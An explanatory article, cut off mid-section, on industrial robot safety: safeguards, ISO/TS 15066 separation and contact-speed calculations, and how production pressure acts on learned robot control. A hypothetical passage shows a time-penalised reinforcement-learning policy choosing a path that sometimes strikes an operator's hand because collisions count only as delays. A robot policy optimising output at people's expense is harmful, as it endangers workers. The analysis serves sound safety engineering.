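# Safety and throughput in industrial robots: how production pressure affects learned control

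## Cycle time, safety margins and learned control

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable mechanical arm that moves parts or tools to do jobs such as welding car bodies, loading machine tools and packing boxes. About five million were in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), and factories installed more than 600,000 that year. A robot earns back its price by working quickly and rarely stopping. It is also fast and strong enough to crush a person who gets in the way, and most ways of preventing this slow or stop the robot, which reduces output. Engineers have dealt with this conflict for decades on robots that repeat a fixed program. They now also train some robots on examples or rewards, and the demand for speed can then affect what those robots learn.

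### One robot cell through a shift

In a hypothetical but ordinary factory, a robot arm inside a fence picks rough castings off a conveyor, loads them into a milling machine and sets the finished ones on a rack. The fenced area and everything in it make up the robot cell. The cycle time, which is the time a robot or cell takes to complete one unit of work, is 30 seconds per casting, so in theory the cell produces 120 castings an hour. In practice, castings jam, grippers drop things and some parts fail inspection, so plants also track throughput, the number of good units completed per hour after accounting for stops and failures.

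A casting lands crooked and jams. The robot halts partway through its program and the conveyor backs up. An operator has to open the gate, go in, pull the casting free, come out, close the gate and restart the cell. If that takes six minutes, the hour ends twelve castings short, and two rejects bring the throughput down to 106, although the cycle time hasn't changed. To make up the twelve in the other 54 minutes, the robot would have to finish a casting every 27 seconds. The operator could also reduce the loss by clearing the jam faster.

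Briefly entering a robot's work area is dangerous because a robot that has stopped may only be waiting for a signal. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, gives an example in its manual for inspectors. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was still in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent its signal, the program resumed, and the arm struck the worker. Older studies from Sweden and Japan, which OSHA cites, found that many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during installation, programming and repair, when people are often within the arm's reach.

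A safety margin is the distance, force or time left between normal operation and harm to a person. A safeguard is a guard, interlock, sensor or procedure that keeps people away from a machine's hazardous motion.

### Ways of protecting people

*Robotics in the Workplace*, from the US government's occupational safety research institute, NIOSH, distinguishes traditional industrial robots, which work in cells and cages away from people, from collaborative robots, which interact with people directly. Methods of protection also divide roughly along these lines.

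Caged robots are normally guarded by fixed fences with interlocked gates. The fence lets the robot run at full speed, and a switch on the gate triggers a protective stop when someone opens it. The safety system commands this kind of stop when a person comes too close or the robot exceeds a limit. Guarding the robot this way doesn't reduce output until someone has to enter, which stops the whole cell.

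A monitored stop shortens the interruption. The motors stay powered while the safety system checks that the robot does not move. Once the sensors confirm that everyone has left, the robot may resume without anyone pressing a restart button. OSHA accepts this only as a supplement to the other collaborative methods.

With speed and separation monitoring, a robot does not have to stop every time someone approaches. Scanners or cameras detect the person and the robot slows. If the person keeps approaching, the robot always stops before reaching them. Standards give a formula for the required distance, which increases with the robot's speed.

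Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below injury limits, which differ by body region. Staying below these limits requires slower motion, and OSHA notes that these robots usually run much slower and carry much less than they physically could. Many cells combine the two methods, so that the robot works fast when the area is empty and slows to a contact-safe speed when somebody comes near.

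Lockout/tagout is the procedure of cutting and locking off a machine's energy before anyone services it. It is slow, but it protects against hazards that no sensor at the gate would detect. In another OSHA case, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the robot's arm hit the worker's hand. A lock on the power supply would have prevented this.

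Some jobs, especially programming, require a person to be next to a live robot. During this work the robot runs in manual mode at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the programmer holds a switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the programmer lets go of the switch or clenches it in fright.

All of these methods depend on safety-rated equipment, which is designed and assessed to perform a safety function with a stated, very low probability of failure. An ordinary program can command a slow speed, but no one may rely on that for protection. OSHA's manual calls for a separate safety function that monitors the speed and keeps the robot from exceeding it. The system that limits the arm is therefore separate from the controller that moves it, whether engineers wrote or trained that controller.

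### Programmed robots and trained robots

A programmer uses a teach pendant, a handheld control unit, to move a conventional robot's arm to one position after another. The controller stores these positions, and the robot runs through them for as long as the job lasts. OSHA calls the resulting motion predictable if the workpiece and surroundings stay constant, but notes that long programs often contain rare movements that surprise people. An engineer can still look up how fast the arm crosses a given part of the cell.

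A learned policy has no such entry to look up. It is a controller that engineers train, on demonstrations or rewards, to map sensor readings to actions. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on some objective. After that, the arm's path depends on what the cameras pick up at each moment. Predicting what such a robot will tend to do requires knowing what the training scored.

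Much of what companies advertise as AI in robots does something other than control motion. The International Federation of Robotics' position paper on the subject lists object recognition, barcode reading, defect detection and predictive maintenance as examples. A robot that finds a part with a trained vision system and then follows a programmed path still has conventional motion control.

In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns to output the action the demonstrator took in the same situation. Training scores the network only on how closely it matches the demonstrator, so the demonstrator's speed or care matters only because the network will copy it.

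Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The robot acts, a formula written by the engineers returns a reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that earn the most total reward. The formula might give points for placing a part in its slot and deduct points for each second and collision. A deduction for unsafe behaviour is a penalty, which enough extra production can outweigh, whereas a constraint is a limit that the policy must satisfy regardless of production gains. Most of this training happens in simulation because early attempts tend to break things. In *Practice Makes Precise*, a post for the chip maker Nvidia, Docca (2026) says researchers are now moving from simulated walking to simulated gear alignment and cable connection.

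Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motion. Skrodelis (2026), in *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment*, describes them as replacing the traditional control pipeline with a single learned model. Most VLAs learn by large-scale imitation. Developers train the network on demonstrations of many tasks, then fine-tune it on the job at hand, teaching it in both stages to reproduce the action a demonstrator took given the same image and instruction. Some developers add reinforcement learning. The electronics and car maker Xiaomi did this with a VLA of 4.7 billion parameters for a humanoid robot in its car factory, according to Soha's *Robot hình người Xiaomi tự lắp ráp ô tô điện*, a Vietnamese news report of March 2026. A separate controller for the robot's balance was trained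 against hundreds of millions of simulated disturbances.

A person's safety appears in none of these objectives unless somebody puts it there, in the demonstrations or in the reward.

### Where production pressure acts

Production pressure means targets, quotas, incentives or commercial deadlines that reward output and penalise stopping or slowing down. It can affect the robot's training objective, the speeds and limits that engineers configure, and the behaviour of people around the machine.

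Production pressure can act on the training objective only when a policy is learned. Engineers can penalize each second in the robot's reward, or they can speed up the demonstrations it learns from. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a VLA built for fast motion, describes a training stage that shortens the demonstrators' slow movements through free space. This is not reckless, since moving slowly through empty space mostly wastes time. But a person's hand may later be in space that was empty during the demonstration, and the policy will already have learned the faster movement.

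On both kinds of robot, engineers set how fast the program or policy runs, how far the scanner's warning zone reaches, and how much force triggers a stop. The pressure on these settings usually comes from the rest of the production line. Soha reports that Xiaomi's robot had to fit a line whose fastest cycle was 76 seconds, and that the company names cycle time and success rate as the core bottleneck to wider use. Safety settings can gradually change under such pressure, and OSHA advises employers to check periodically that the speed limit has not increased. It recommends comparing checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to check quickly whether anyone has changed them since the last inspection.

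OSHA lists time pressure among the sources of robot hazards, and says it comes from employers and sometimes from workers themselves. In the rush to restart, people skip shutdown steps or fail to notice that a colleague is still inside. To save a few of those six minutes, the operator of the milling cell might climb in without stopping the robot properly. This can happen whether or not the robot's controller is learned, because the decision is the operator's.

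Each of these calls for a different remedy. A stronger fence doesn't correct a reward function that overvalues speed, and correcting that function still leaves the gate switch that somebody has taped over. But the problems affect one another. Suppose a learned policy cuts the milling cell's cycle time to 27 seconds per casting but jams three times an hour, where the old program jammed once. If each jam stops the cell for six minutes, the cell runs for 42 minutes an hour and makes 93 castings, down from 108. The plant loses output, an operator enters the cell three times as often, and everybody has more reason to hurry.

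### Learned control in factories by late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics does not report how many of the five million robots in its total use learned policies. Humanoid robots are a rough stand-in, since many of the factory trials that companies publicise use them. About 7,000 were sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, or little more than one for every hundred industrial robots installed that year. Many went to research institutions or companies collecting training data, while carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers per plant. Humanoid sales could understate the use of learned policies, because ordinary arms can run them too. They could also overstate it, because most current humanoid applications are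 specialised and often need a remote human operator, according to a federation release carried by Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026). In the same release, the federation finds no strong business case for humanoids, particularly in industrial settings.

Xiaomi has published one of the fuller records. In March 2026 its humanoid fitted nuts for three hours, with a success rate of 90.2 per cent at the 76-second cycle. If it held that pace throughout, it ran about 142 cycles and failed in about 14. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that by July the company claimed 98 per cent, though only in some tasks. In November the robot worked its first eight-hour shift at the car factory, sorting side covers for centre consoles, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics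 Progress* (2026). Xiaomi said that the robot had met the station's daily demand and released a video at a hundred times normal speed. Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) points out that the company left out how many parts the robot handled, how often it succeeded over the full shift and how often a person had to step in. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot work out the throughput or how often someone had to go near the machine.

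BMW's trial in Spartanburg, South Carolina, ran longer. Over ten months, a Figure 02 humanoid using motions trained beforehand in controlled settings placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 operating hours, according to BMWBlog's *BMW Deploys Humanoid Robots in Europe for the First Time* (2026). That averages one part every 50 seconds. According to the same article, the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Those shifts would total more than 2,000 hours over ten months, so the robot seems to have been idle for a good part of them or missed some entirely. BMW planned a full pilot with a different humanoid in Leipzig for summer 2026.

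Learned control has had mixed results on ordinary robot arms. In March 2026 the start-up Skild AI said that its general-purpose model would run robots on Foxconn's server assembly lines in Houston, which the companies described as an early commercial deployment (The Indian Express, *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*). Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action (VLA) model for a single packing job at a Siemens factory in Erlangen and reported success rates below expectations (*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*).

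Logistics leads manufacturing in combining AI with robots, according to *AI in robotics* (Wiley Industry News, 2026). The warehouse-robot company Nomagic told Fortune (2026) that it runs a vision-language-action (VLA) model at paying customers' sites. Nomagic uses the model for cases in which a robot gets stuck and requests human help, and says that it has roughly halved them. If that holds up, it is the most interesting of these claims for safety, because it would mean more output and fewer occasions for anyone to approach the robot.

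Nearly all of these figures come from companies promoting a product. Even if the figures are accurate, they describe only pilots and a few early commercial lines, compared with five million other robots. That is far too few for injury records to contain much evidence about learned control. Those records mostly concern programmed robots and the people who work around them.

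## What the separation and force calculations say about speed

Engineers can work out a good deal about safe robot speeds from mechanics, without injury records. One formula gives the distance a robot needs to stop before a person reaches it. Another gives the speed at which it may touch someone without causing pain. Both appear in ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's 2016 specification for collaborative robots. They depend on the arm's speed, weight and braking rate, so they apply to trained robots as well as programmed ones, although researchers tested them with programmed motions.

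### The distance a robot needs to stop

The protective separation distance, Sp, is the smallest gap at which speed and separation monitoring can still halt the robot in time. If the gap shrinks below Sp, the safety system commands a stop. The specification adds up six distances:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, counting both reaction time and braking time.
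- Sr is how far the robot moves during the reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or another part of the body can get into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it.
- Zd is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the possible error in the robot's own measured position.

In this illustrative example, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default walking speed. The system takes 0.1 s to react, the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s², C is 0.2 m and the two position errors total 0.1 m.

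At 1.0 m/s the arm needs 1.0 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4 s to brake. With the 0.1 s delay before braking starts, it stops 0.5 s after the person crosses the line. In that time the person walks 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m. The arm travels 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before braking and 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 0.20 m while braking. With the fixed 0.30 m for intrusion and errors, the total is 1.40 m. The total is 0.88 m at 0.5 m/s and 2.74 m at 2.0 m/s.

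| | How to calculate it | Robot at 0.5 m/s | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking time | speed ÷ 2.5 | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.8 s |
| Sh | 1.6 × (0.1 + braking time) | 0.48 m | 0.80 m | 1.44 m |
| Sr | speed × 0.1 | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Ss | speed² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m |
| C | fixed | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Zd + Zr | fixed | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
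| Sp | sum | 0.88 m | 1.40 m | 2.74 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of each total. A faster arm needs more room mainly because it takes longer to brake, and the person keeps walking during that time. The arm's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so it is negligible at 0.5 m/s but considerable at 2.0 m/s.

Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculated the separation distance for a KUKA LBR iiwa arm moving at up to 1 m/s. The arm took 0.43 s to stop after a reaction time of 0.1 s. They set C to zero because nobody could enter the workspace undetected, and got a distance of 1.17 m. They say they relaxed the specification slightly by using the arm's average speed during braking. The stricter method uses its top speed throughout and gives 1.38 m.

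Many installations measure the gap from the robot's base, which adds the arm's reach to the distance required. With the 0.8 m reach of the KUKA arm, the illustrative robot would need a clear circle of 15.2 square metres at 1.0 m/s and 8.9 square metres at 0.5 m/s. Doubling the speed therefore requires about 70% more clear floor, which people in a busy factory will want to walk across.

### What stops cost in output

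A robot with a 10 s cycle makes 360 units an hour if nothing interrupts it. Suppose people enter its zone so often that it stands still 20% of the time. It then works for 80% of the hour, the average cycle becomes 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 s, and output falls to 288 units. (Adding 20% to the 10 s would give 12 s, but the 20% is a share of the whole hour, waiting included.)

A robot that ran at 80% of the speed and never stopped would also make 288 units, if it moved for the whole cycle. In the example above, slowing from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s reduces the separation distance from 1.40 to 1.18 m. If the people who cause the stops pass between 1.18 and 1.40 m from the robot, the plant loses nothing by running it slower and may gain.

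It is often better to slow the robot only while somebody is near. If an operator spends that 20% of the time at a bench 1.0 m from the arm, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s has to stop whenever the operator is there. At 0.5 m/s it needs only 0.88 m of separation, so it can keep working at half its usual rate. Ignoring the time spent changing speed, the robot then produces 324 units in the hour.

The rules for stopping and restarting matter too. The US standards institute NIST was helping to write the separation part of the specification, and *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes the robot and laser scanners NIST used to try out a draft. The draft allowed the robot to stop but not to slow down. It also ignored which way the person was moving, so the robot stayed still while someone walked away from it. The robot normally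 required a person to press a button after every protective stop, and the researchers had to build a custom interface to let it restart by itself. They wrote that "a robot standing still is very safe yet very unproductive" and called for a way to measure both safety and productivity.

Marvel (2013), one of the team, proposed such a metric in *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces*. It rates a monitoring method by how well it keeps robot and person apart and by its effect on productivity. The safety part encloses the robot and each obstacle in simple bounding regions and accounts for sensor noise. When two regions overlap during an evaluation, the metric reports the percentage of volume that has penetrated, so a slight overlap counts as a smaller failure than a deep one. This is more informative than a pass or fail, especially for comparing two methods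 that both fail occasionally. However, the percentage doesn't measure the probability of injury, and a plant would have to decide how much output a percentage point is worth.

### The speed at which a robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting permits contact, so the arm's speed at impact must be limited. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation of this limit step by step. They treat the robot as a single mass mR moving at speed v, the body part as a mass mH at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k.

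The arm arrives with kinetic energy ½mRv². It compresses the flesh and pushes the body part until both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is mRv ÷ (mR + mH). Compression is greatest at that moment. The total kinetic energy of the two masses is then ½μv² less than the arm's initial kinetic energy, where μ = mRmH ÷ (mR + mH) is called the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses.

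The missing energy is in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F² ÷ 2k. Setting ½μv² equal to F² ÷ 2k and solving for the speed gives

v = F ÷ √(μk)

where F is now the largest force that the body part may bear. The same equation shows that doubling the speed doubles the peak force.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for the chest as a maximum force of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The moving parts of the KUKA arm weigh 23.9 kg. Under the specification, the arm's effective mass is half of that plus the payload, or 11.95 kg when the arm is empty. The reduced mass μ of the arm and chest is then 9.2 kg, and the permitted speed is 140 ÷ √(9.2 × 25,000) = 0.29 m/s.

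That limit applies to sustained pressing. For an impact shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, and 280 N gives a speed of 0.58 m/s. But the specification also limits pressure, and Svarny's group calculated the speed from that limit. They assumed that the arm would touch the chest over one square centimetre, where the pressure limit for a brief impact allows only 240 N. This gave 0.50 m/s, so an arm capable of 1 m/s must slow to half its speed whenever it might hit someone's chest. The group ran the arm at 0.42 m/s to leave a safety margin, and stopped it near a person's head, where the specification permits no contact of this kind.

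If the gripper holds a 7 kg part, the robot's effective mass rises to 18.95 kg, μ rises to 12.9 kg, and the speed limit falls from 0.50 to 0.42 m/s. That would use up the group's allowance. A sharp edge on the part lowers the limit much further, because the same force then presses on less skin. If the edge touches only a fifth of a square centimetre, the limit drops below 0.09 m/s. *Methods for considering safety in design of robotics applications featuring human-robot collaboration* (Saenz, Behrens and colleagues, 2020) describes this situation at a car-industry workstation, where the robot would lift 7 kg steel brackets out of a pallet. The designer in its example chooses separation monitoring because the brackets have sharp edges that nobody should touch.

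Beyond a certain point, making the robot heavier hardly changes the speed the formula permits. However heavy the arm, μ for the chest stays below 40 kg, so the limit for a brief impact never falls below 0.24 m/s. Zanella and his co-authors argue that when a person has their back to a wall, and so cannot be pushed away like someone free to move, engineers should treat the body's mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot's full effective mass. For the sustained limit of 140 N, this lowers the permitted speed from 0.29 to 0.26 m/s with an empty gripper and from 0.25 to 0.20 m/s with the 7 kg part. The specification itself leaves the masses unchanged and only lowers the permitted force.

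Robots must move more slowly around hands than around chests because hands are stiffer. For a clamped hand, *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculates a speed limit of 0.16 m/s for a KUKA arm and 0.13 m/s for a heavier one from Universal Robots. Both arms are light by industrial standards. At 0.13 m/s, moving a part one metre takes almost eight seconds.

Which method reduces output less depends on how long people stay near the robot. In *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues recommend separation monitoring where people come by only occasionally, since the robot can run at full speed the rest of the time. They recommend force limiting where somebody works beside the robot for long periods, because under separation monitoring it would hardly ever move. They also combine the two, letting the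 robot approach a person faster than separation monitoring alone would allow, as long as it can slow to the contact limit before touching them. In their example, with a robot of 14 kg effective mass and a person's upper arm, the contact limit allows a higher speed than separation monitoring at distances under 130 mm.

This distance is very short, and it comes from a simplified separation rule that leaves out the person's movement. In the illustrative cell above, with somebody walking towards the robot, separation monitoring would already be the stricter method at about 0.64 m. Permitting gentle contact therefore starts to help much further from the robot than their example suggests.

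### Where the inputs come from

Someone has to supply every number in these formulas, and a small change in one of them can save a lot of floor space or allow a much higher speed. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross (2016) discuss the separation equation's input values, how to implement it and what performance to expect, and support this with analysis and tests. They assign the monitoring to an external observer system, so the sensor's delays and errors add to the robot's.

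Szabo's team measured these delays on the NIST testbed. They drove the robot past a light beam at different speeds, recorded where it stopped, and from this calculated a reaction time of 0.113 s and a deceleration of 5.0 m/s². When they repeated the runs with the laser scanners, they found that detection took another 0.251 s. In the illustrative cell, each additional tenth of a second of delay adds 26 cm to Sp at 1.0 m/s, so increasing the total delay from 0.1 s to the testbed's 0.364 s would raise Sp from 1.40 to about 2.09 m. The team had not tried to speed up the data links and considered the delays too long for real use.

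They also calculated how far off these figures might be. For the delay, they used 0.41 s, which covers the slow end of the range. For braking, they used the central estimate of 5.0 m/s², although the slow end was 4.55. With the robot and a person both moving at 2 m/s, the slower braking would add 12 cm to the separation distance. Their worked example gives 2.15 m for a robot moving at 0.5 m/s, but it also seems to omit the 0.25 m they allow for the robot's body.

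The researchers tested the system by pushing a mannequin on a rolling platform towards the moving robot. The robot stopped in time at 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, but at 2.0 m/s it was still moving when the mannequin reached the distance that counted as contact. The team suggested that uncertainty about the mannequin's position could explain this. The optimistic braking figure may also have contributed. These researchers were helping to write a standard and still left a quarter of a metre out of a calculation, so hurried engineers probably make similar mistakes sometimes.

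Underestimating the stopping time is a particularly awkward error because the robot goes on working normally. Suppose the arm in the illustrative cell really brakes at 2.0 m/s², perhaps because it now carries heavier parts, while the scanner still uses the distance calculated for 2.5 m/s². At 1.0 m/s, the required separation is 1.61 m, but the scanner allows only 1.40 m. The robot and person together cover 1.31 m before the arm stops, so even if the sensors are accurate and detect the person at once, only 9 cm remains of the 30 cm meant for intrusion and measurement errors. People seldom walk straight at a robot at full pace, so the cell could run like this for years without anyone noticing. The shorter distance also means fewer stops and more output, so a plant under production pressure has little reason to measure again.

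Published stopping data can err in the other direction, by overstating how long a robot takes to stop. Robot makers have to state stopping times and distances at 33, 66 and 100% of speed, load and extension. Wartenberg, in *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration*, complains that some seem to copy the worst case into every row. In one maker's data, the stopping time appeared to level off near 0.4 s even as the speed approached zero. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, so the robot must keep that distance even when it is moving very slowly. Wartenberg worked for Veo Robotics, which sold a system that recalculates the distance thirty times a second and would benefit from better data. Even so, the complaint is plausible, and a planning method from Saenz and colleagues shrank the separation area around one robot at full speed by as much as 66%.

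The calculation assumes a speed for the person. At 2.0 m/s, the speed NIST used in its fixed-speed trials, the distance in the example would be 1.60 m instead of 1.40 m, and someone running would be faster than either assumed speed. None of the six terms covers a person the sensors cannot see. Szabo's team noted that one person could hide another from the laser scanners. They had written software to find the hidden areas but had not yet connected it to the system that stops the robot.

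### Disputes over the pain limits

The force and pressure limits come largely from a University of Mainz project in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. A collision with a robot is usually quick, so the specification multiplies the slow limits by a factor for brief impacts. There was little evidence for this step. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019) presented slides on a search for impact studies on volunteers in which bruising was the worst outcome permitted, and concluded that the available data were insufficient. In its project report for Germany's accident insurers (Fraunhofer IFF, 2019), the institute calls most of the limits provisional, because the committee had no complete set of verified values when it published them.

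The institute then ran its own tests between 2015 and 2019, striking and pinching more than 100 volunteers with a pendulum and a pressing device. DGUV's *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, the insurers' summary, reports that these tests produced new stiffness values and force and pressure limits for all 29 body parts, for both slow and sudden contact. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of the main robot standard still adopted the old method and limits unchanged.

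Some researchers consider the limits too strict because they are set at the onset of pain, which comes well before injury. Svarny's paper cites work that uses less conservative limits based on impact data. A factory that adopted injury thresholds could run its robots faster, but its workers would have to accept occasional contact that hurts but does not injure them, and the people who set production targets rarely work next to the robots. Better impact tests cannot settle whether that is acceptable.

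Estimating a robot arm's effective mass as half the weight of its moving parts ignores posture, even though an outstretched arm and a folded one hit with different effective masses. Zanella's group cites experiments in which this estimate was often too cautious and reduced productivity, but in some postures failed to account for effects that could endanger people. Lucci and colleagues make the same criticism and calculate the mass from the arm's actual posture.

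Measuring the impact directly avoids some of these estimates, but the springs in the measuring devices are sometimes stiffer or softer than the body part they represent. IFA, a German occupational-safety institute, therefore publishes a table for converting the readings.

### The speed to enter for a learned policy

For the separation formula, Svarny's group measured the robot's top speed while the arm ran its task without interruption. That works for a fixed program, but a learned policy might exceed the measured speed in response to an unfamiliar camera image. For a learned policy, the formula should use the limit that the safety-rated speed monitor enforces, even if the policy rarely comes near it. Engineers can then train the policy to move faster within that limit, and the robot will need more floor space only if someone raises the limit.

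Systems that use the robot's measured speed need less space while it moves slowly, but the NIST version assumed that the speed would stay constant during the reaction time. Suppose the illustrative robot is moving at 0.5 m/s, with a calculated distance of 0.88 m, and its policy starts to accelerate the arm at 2.5 m/s² just as a person crosses the line. By the time the brakes act, the arm is moving at 0.75 m/s and needs about 1.12 m. The same can happen with a programmed robot, but an engineer can check the program beforehand. For a learned policy, the calculation has to allow for the highest acceleration that the robot's limits permit.

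## What optimisation theory predicts when a robot learns to work faster

The separation and force formulas give a robot's maximum safe speed. Whether a trained robot moves at that speed or tries to exceed it depends on its reward. Reinforcement learning is a form of optimisation, so simple algebra can predict much about the result before anyone runs the robot.

### A reward that counts time

The simplest way to train a robot to work quickly is to subtract one point for every time step until it finishes. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, call this a minimum-time task. In their main example, a simulated arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target and nearly stop there. An arm that takes 300 steps scores −300, and it can improve that score only by finishing sooner.

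Engineers have good reasons to reward a robot arm for reaching its target in minimum time, although many reward it for being close to the target because it then learns faster. Vasan and colleagues trained 30 policies with each type of reward. The minimum-time policies ended up reaching the target roughly three times as fast in an easy version of the task and twice as fast in a harder one. Four real robots also learned from camera images within two to three hours using the minimum-time reward.

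But the score doesn't measure harm to people. Suppose the direct path to a rack takes 25 steps and passes a spot where an operator sometimes rests a hand, while a detour takes 30. If the arm hits the hand once in a thousand moves, and each collision delays it by 100 steps, the direct path scores −25.1 on average and the detour scores −30. Training will favour the direct path, because the injuries count only as delays, which average a tenth of a step per move.

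Vasan and colleagues follow the principle that a reward should state what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. That seems right, but in a factory the designer also wants the robot not to hit anybody, and this requirement is easy to leave out of the reward when the simulation contains no people.

Discounting can also create time pressure without an explicit time penalty. Most reinforcement learning multiplies rewards by a factor slightly below one for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a point for placing a part is worth 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) shows that maximising a discounted success reward amounts to minimising the time to the goal. Large models are now trained on time-based rewards too. In *π∗0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model with a reward that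 deducted one point for each step and a large number of points for failure.

Some engineers penalise forceful movement. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025), a two-jointed arm loses one point per step plus a tenth of the square of its action. With both joints at full torque, it loses 1.2 points a step. Halving the torque reduces this to 1.05, but an arm that accelerates for half the distance and brakes for the other half then takes about 40% longer. By this rough calculation, the arm loses about a quarter more points over the whole move, so the penalty for force is too small to slow it down.

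### A penalty and a limit compared

How much a penalty changes the robot's behaviour depends on what output is worth. Let the output of a robot moving at speed s be worth w·s, and let the risk cost λ·s². The square is reasonable because kinetic energy and braking distance both grow with the square of the speed. The score is then

w·s − λ·s²

A small increase in speed adds w to the score per unit of speed and subtracts 2λs. The score is highest where these two rates are equal, at s = w/(2λ).

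With λ = 1 and w = 2, the best speed is 1 m/s. If orders increase and somebody doubles w to 4, the best speed becomes 2 m/s and the arm carries four times the kinetic energy. Nobody has changed the penalty or decided to accept more risk, but the extra production now outweighs the penalty for moving faster.

Now suppose the engineers also limit the robot's speed to 1.2 m/s. At w = 2 this constraint changes nothing, because the best speed is already lower. At w = 4 the constraint is binding, so the robot runs at 1.2 m/s, and it would still do so if w rose to 6.

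| Value of output, w | Speed with the penalty alone | Relative kinetic energy with the penalty alone | Speed with the limit added | Marginal gain from relaxing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 m/s | 1 | 1.0 m/s | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 m/s | 4 | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3.0 m/s | 9 | 1.2 m/s | 3.6 |

At the speed limit, the marginal gain from extra speed is w − 2λs, which for w = 4 is 4 − 2.4 = 1.6. Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.3 m/s would add about 0.15 to the score. The constraint keeps the robot's speed unchanged, but production pressure still gives people a reason to loosen the limit, and that reason gets stronger as output becomes more valuable.

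People can also loosen a penalty, and this is harder to notice. Halving λ raises the speed exactly as much as doubling w. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers of neural networks should write non-negotiable requirements as constraints, partly because lowering a penalty weight "can pass for hyperparameter tuning", the routine adjustment of training settings. The paper is not about robots, but this argument applies to them with little change. If an engineer halves λ to meet a cycle-time target, the training script contains a changed coefficient, but nobody can tell from it how fast the arm will go. If the engineer instead raises the speed limit from 1.2 to 1.5 m/s, anyone can check the new number against the robot.

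Sometimes no penalty weight gives the required result. If the risk in the example cost λ·s instead of λ·s², the score would be (w − λ)·s. The best speed would then be the highest the motors allow for any λ below w, and zero for any λ above w, so no λ would make 1.2 m/s the one best speed. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a slightly more complicated function, and they had a similar problem in practice when training a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried hit the target, while a method that adjusts the weight during training hit it with 15 of 20 settings. They concede that a finer search might well have found a weight that worked, and that penalties suit preferences without a clear threshold. Smooth motion is probably such a preference, but keeping the arm away from people's heads is not.

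### Constrained Markov decision processes

A robot makes many decisions in each cycle, so a realistic model needs more than one speed. Researchers usually start from a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. In the milling cell, the state might include the operator's location and the position and speed of every joint, and an action might be the arm's next small movement.

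A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost for each state and action, and a threshold ξ for the total. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the most popular version:

maximise Vr subject to Vc ≤ ξ

Here Vr is a policy's average total reward over a run, and Vc is its average total safety cost.

The Lagrangian method turns this constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight. Training maximises

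Vr − κ(Vc − ξ)

where κ is called the multiplier and usually starts at zero. After each round, the algorithm raises κ if the policy exceeded the threshold. If the policy stayed below it, the algorithm lowers κ, though never below zero.

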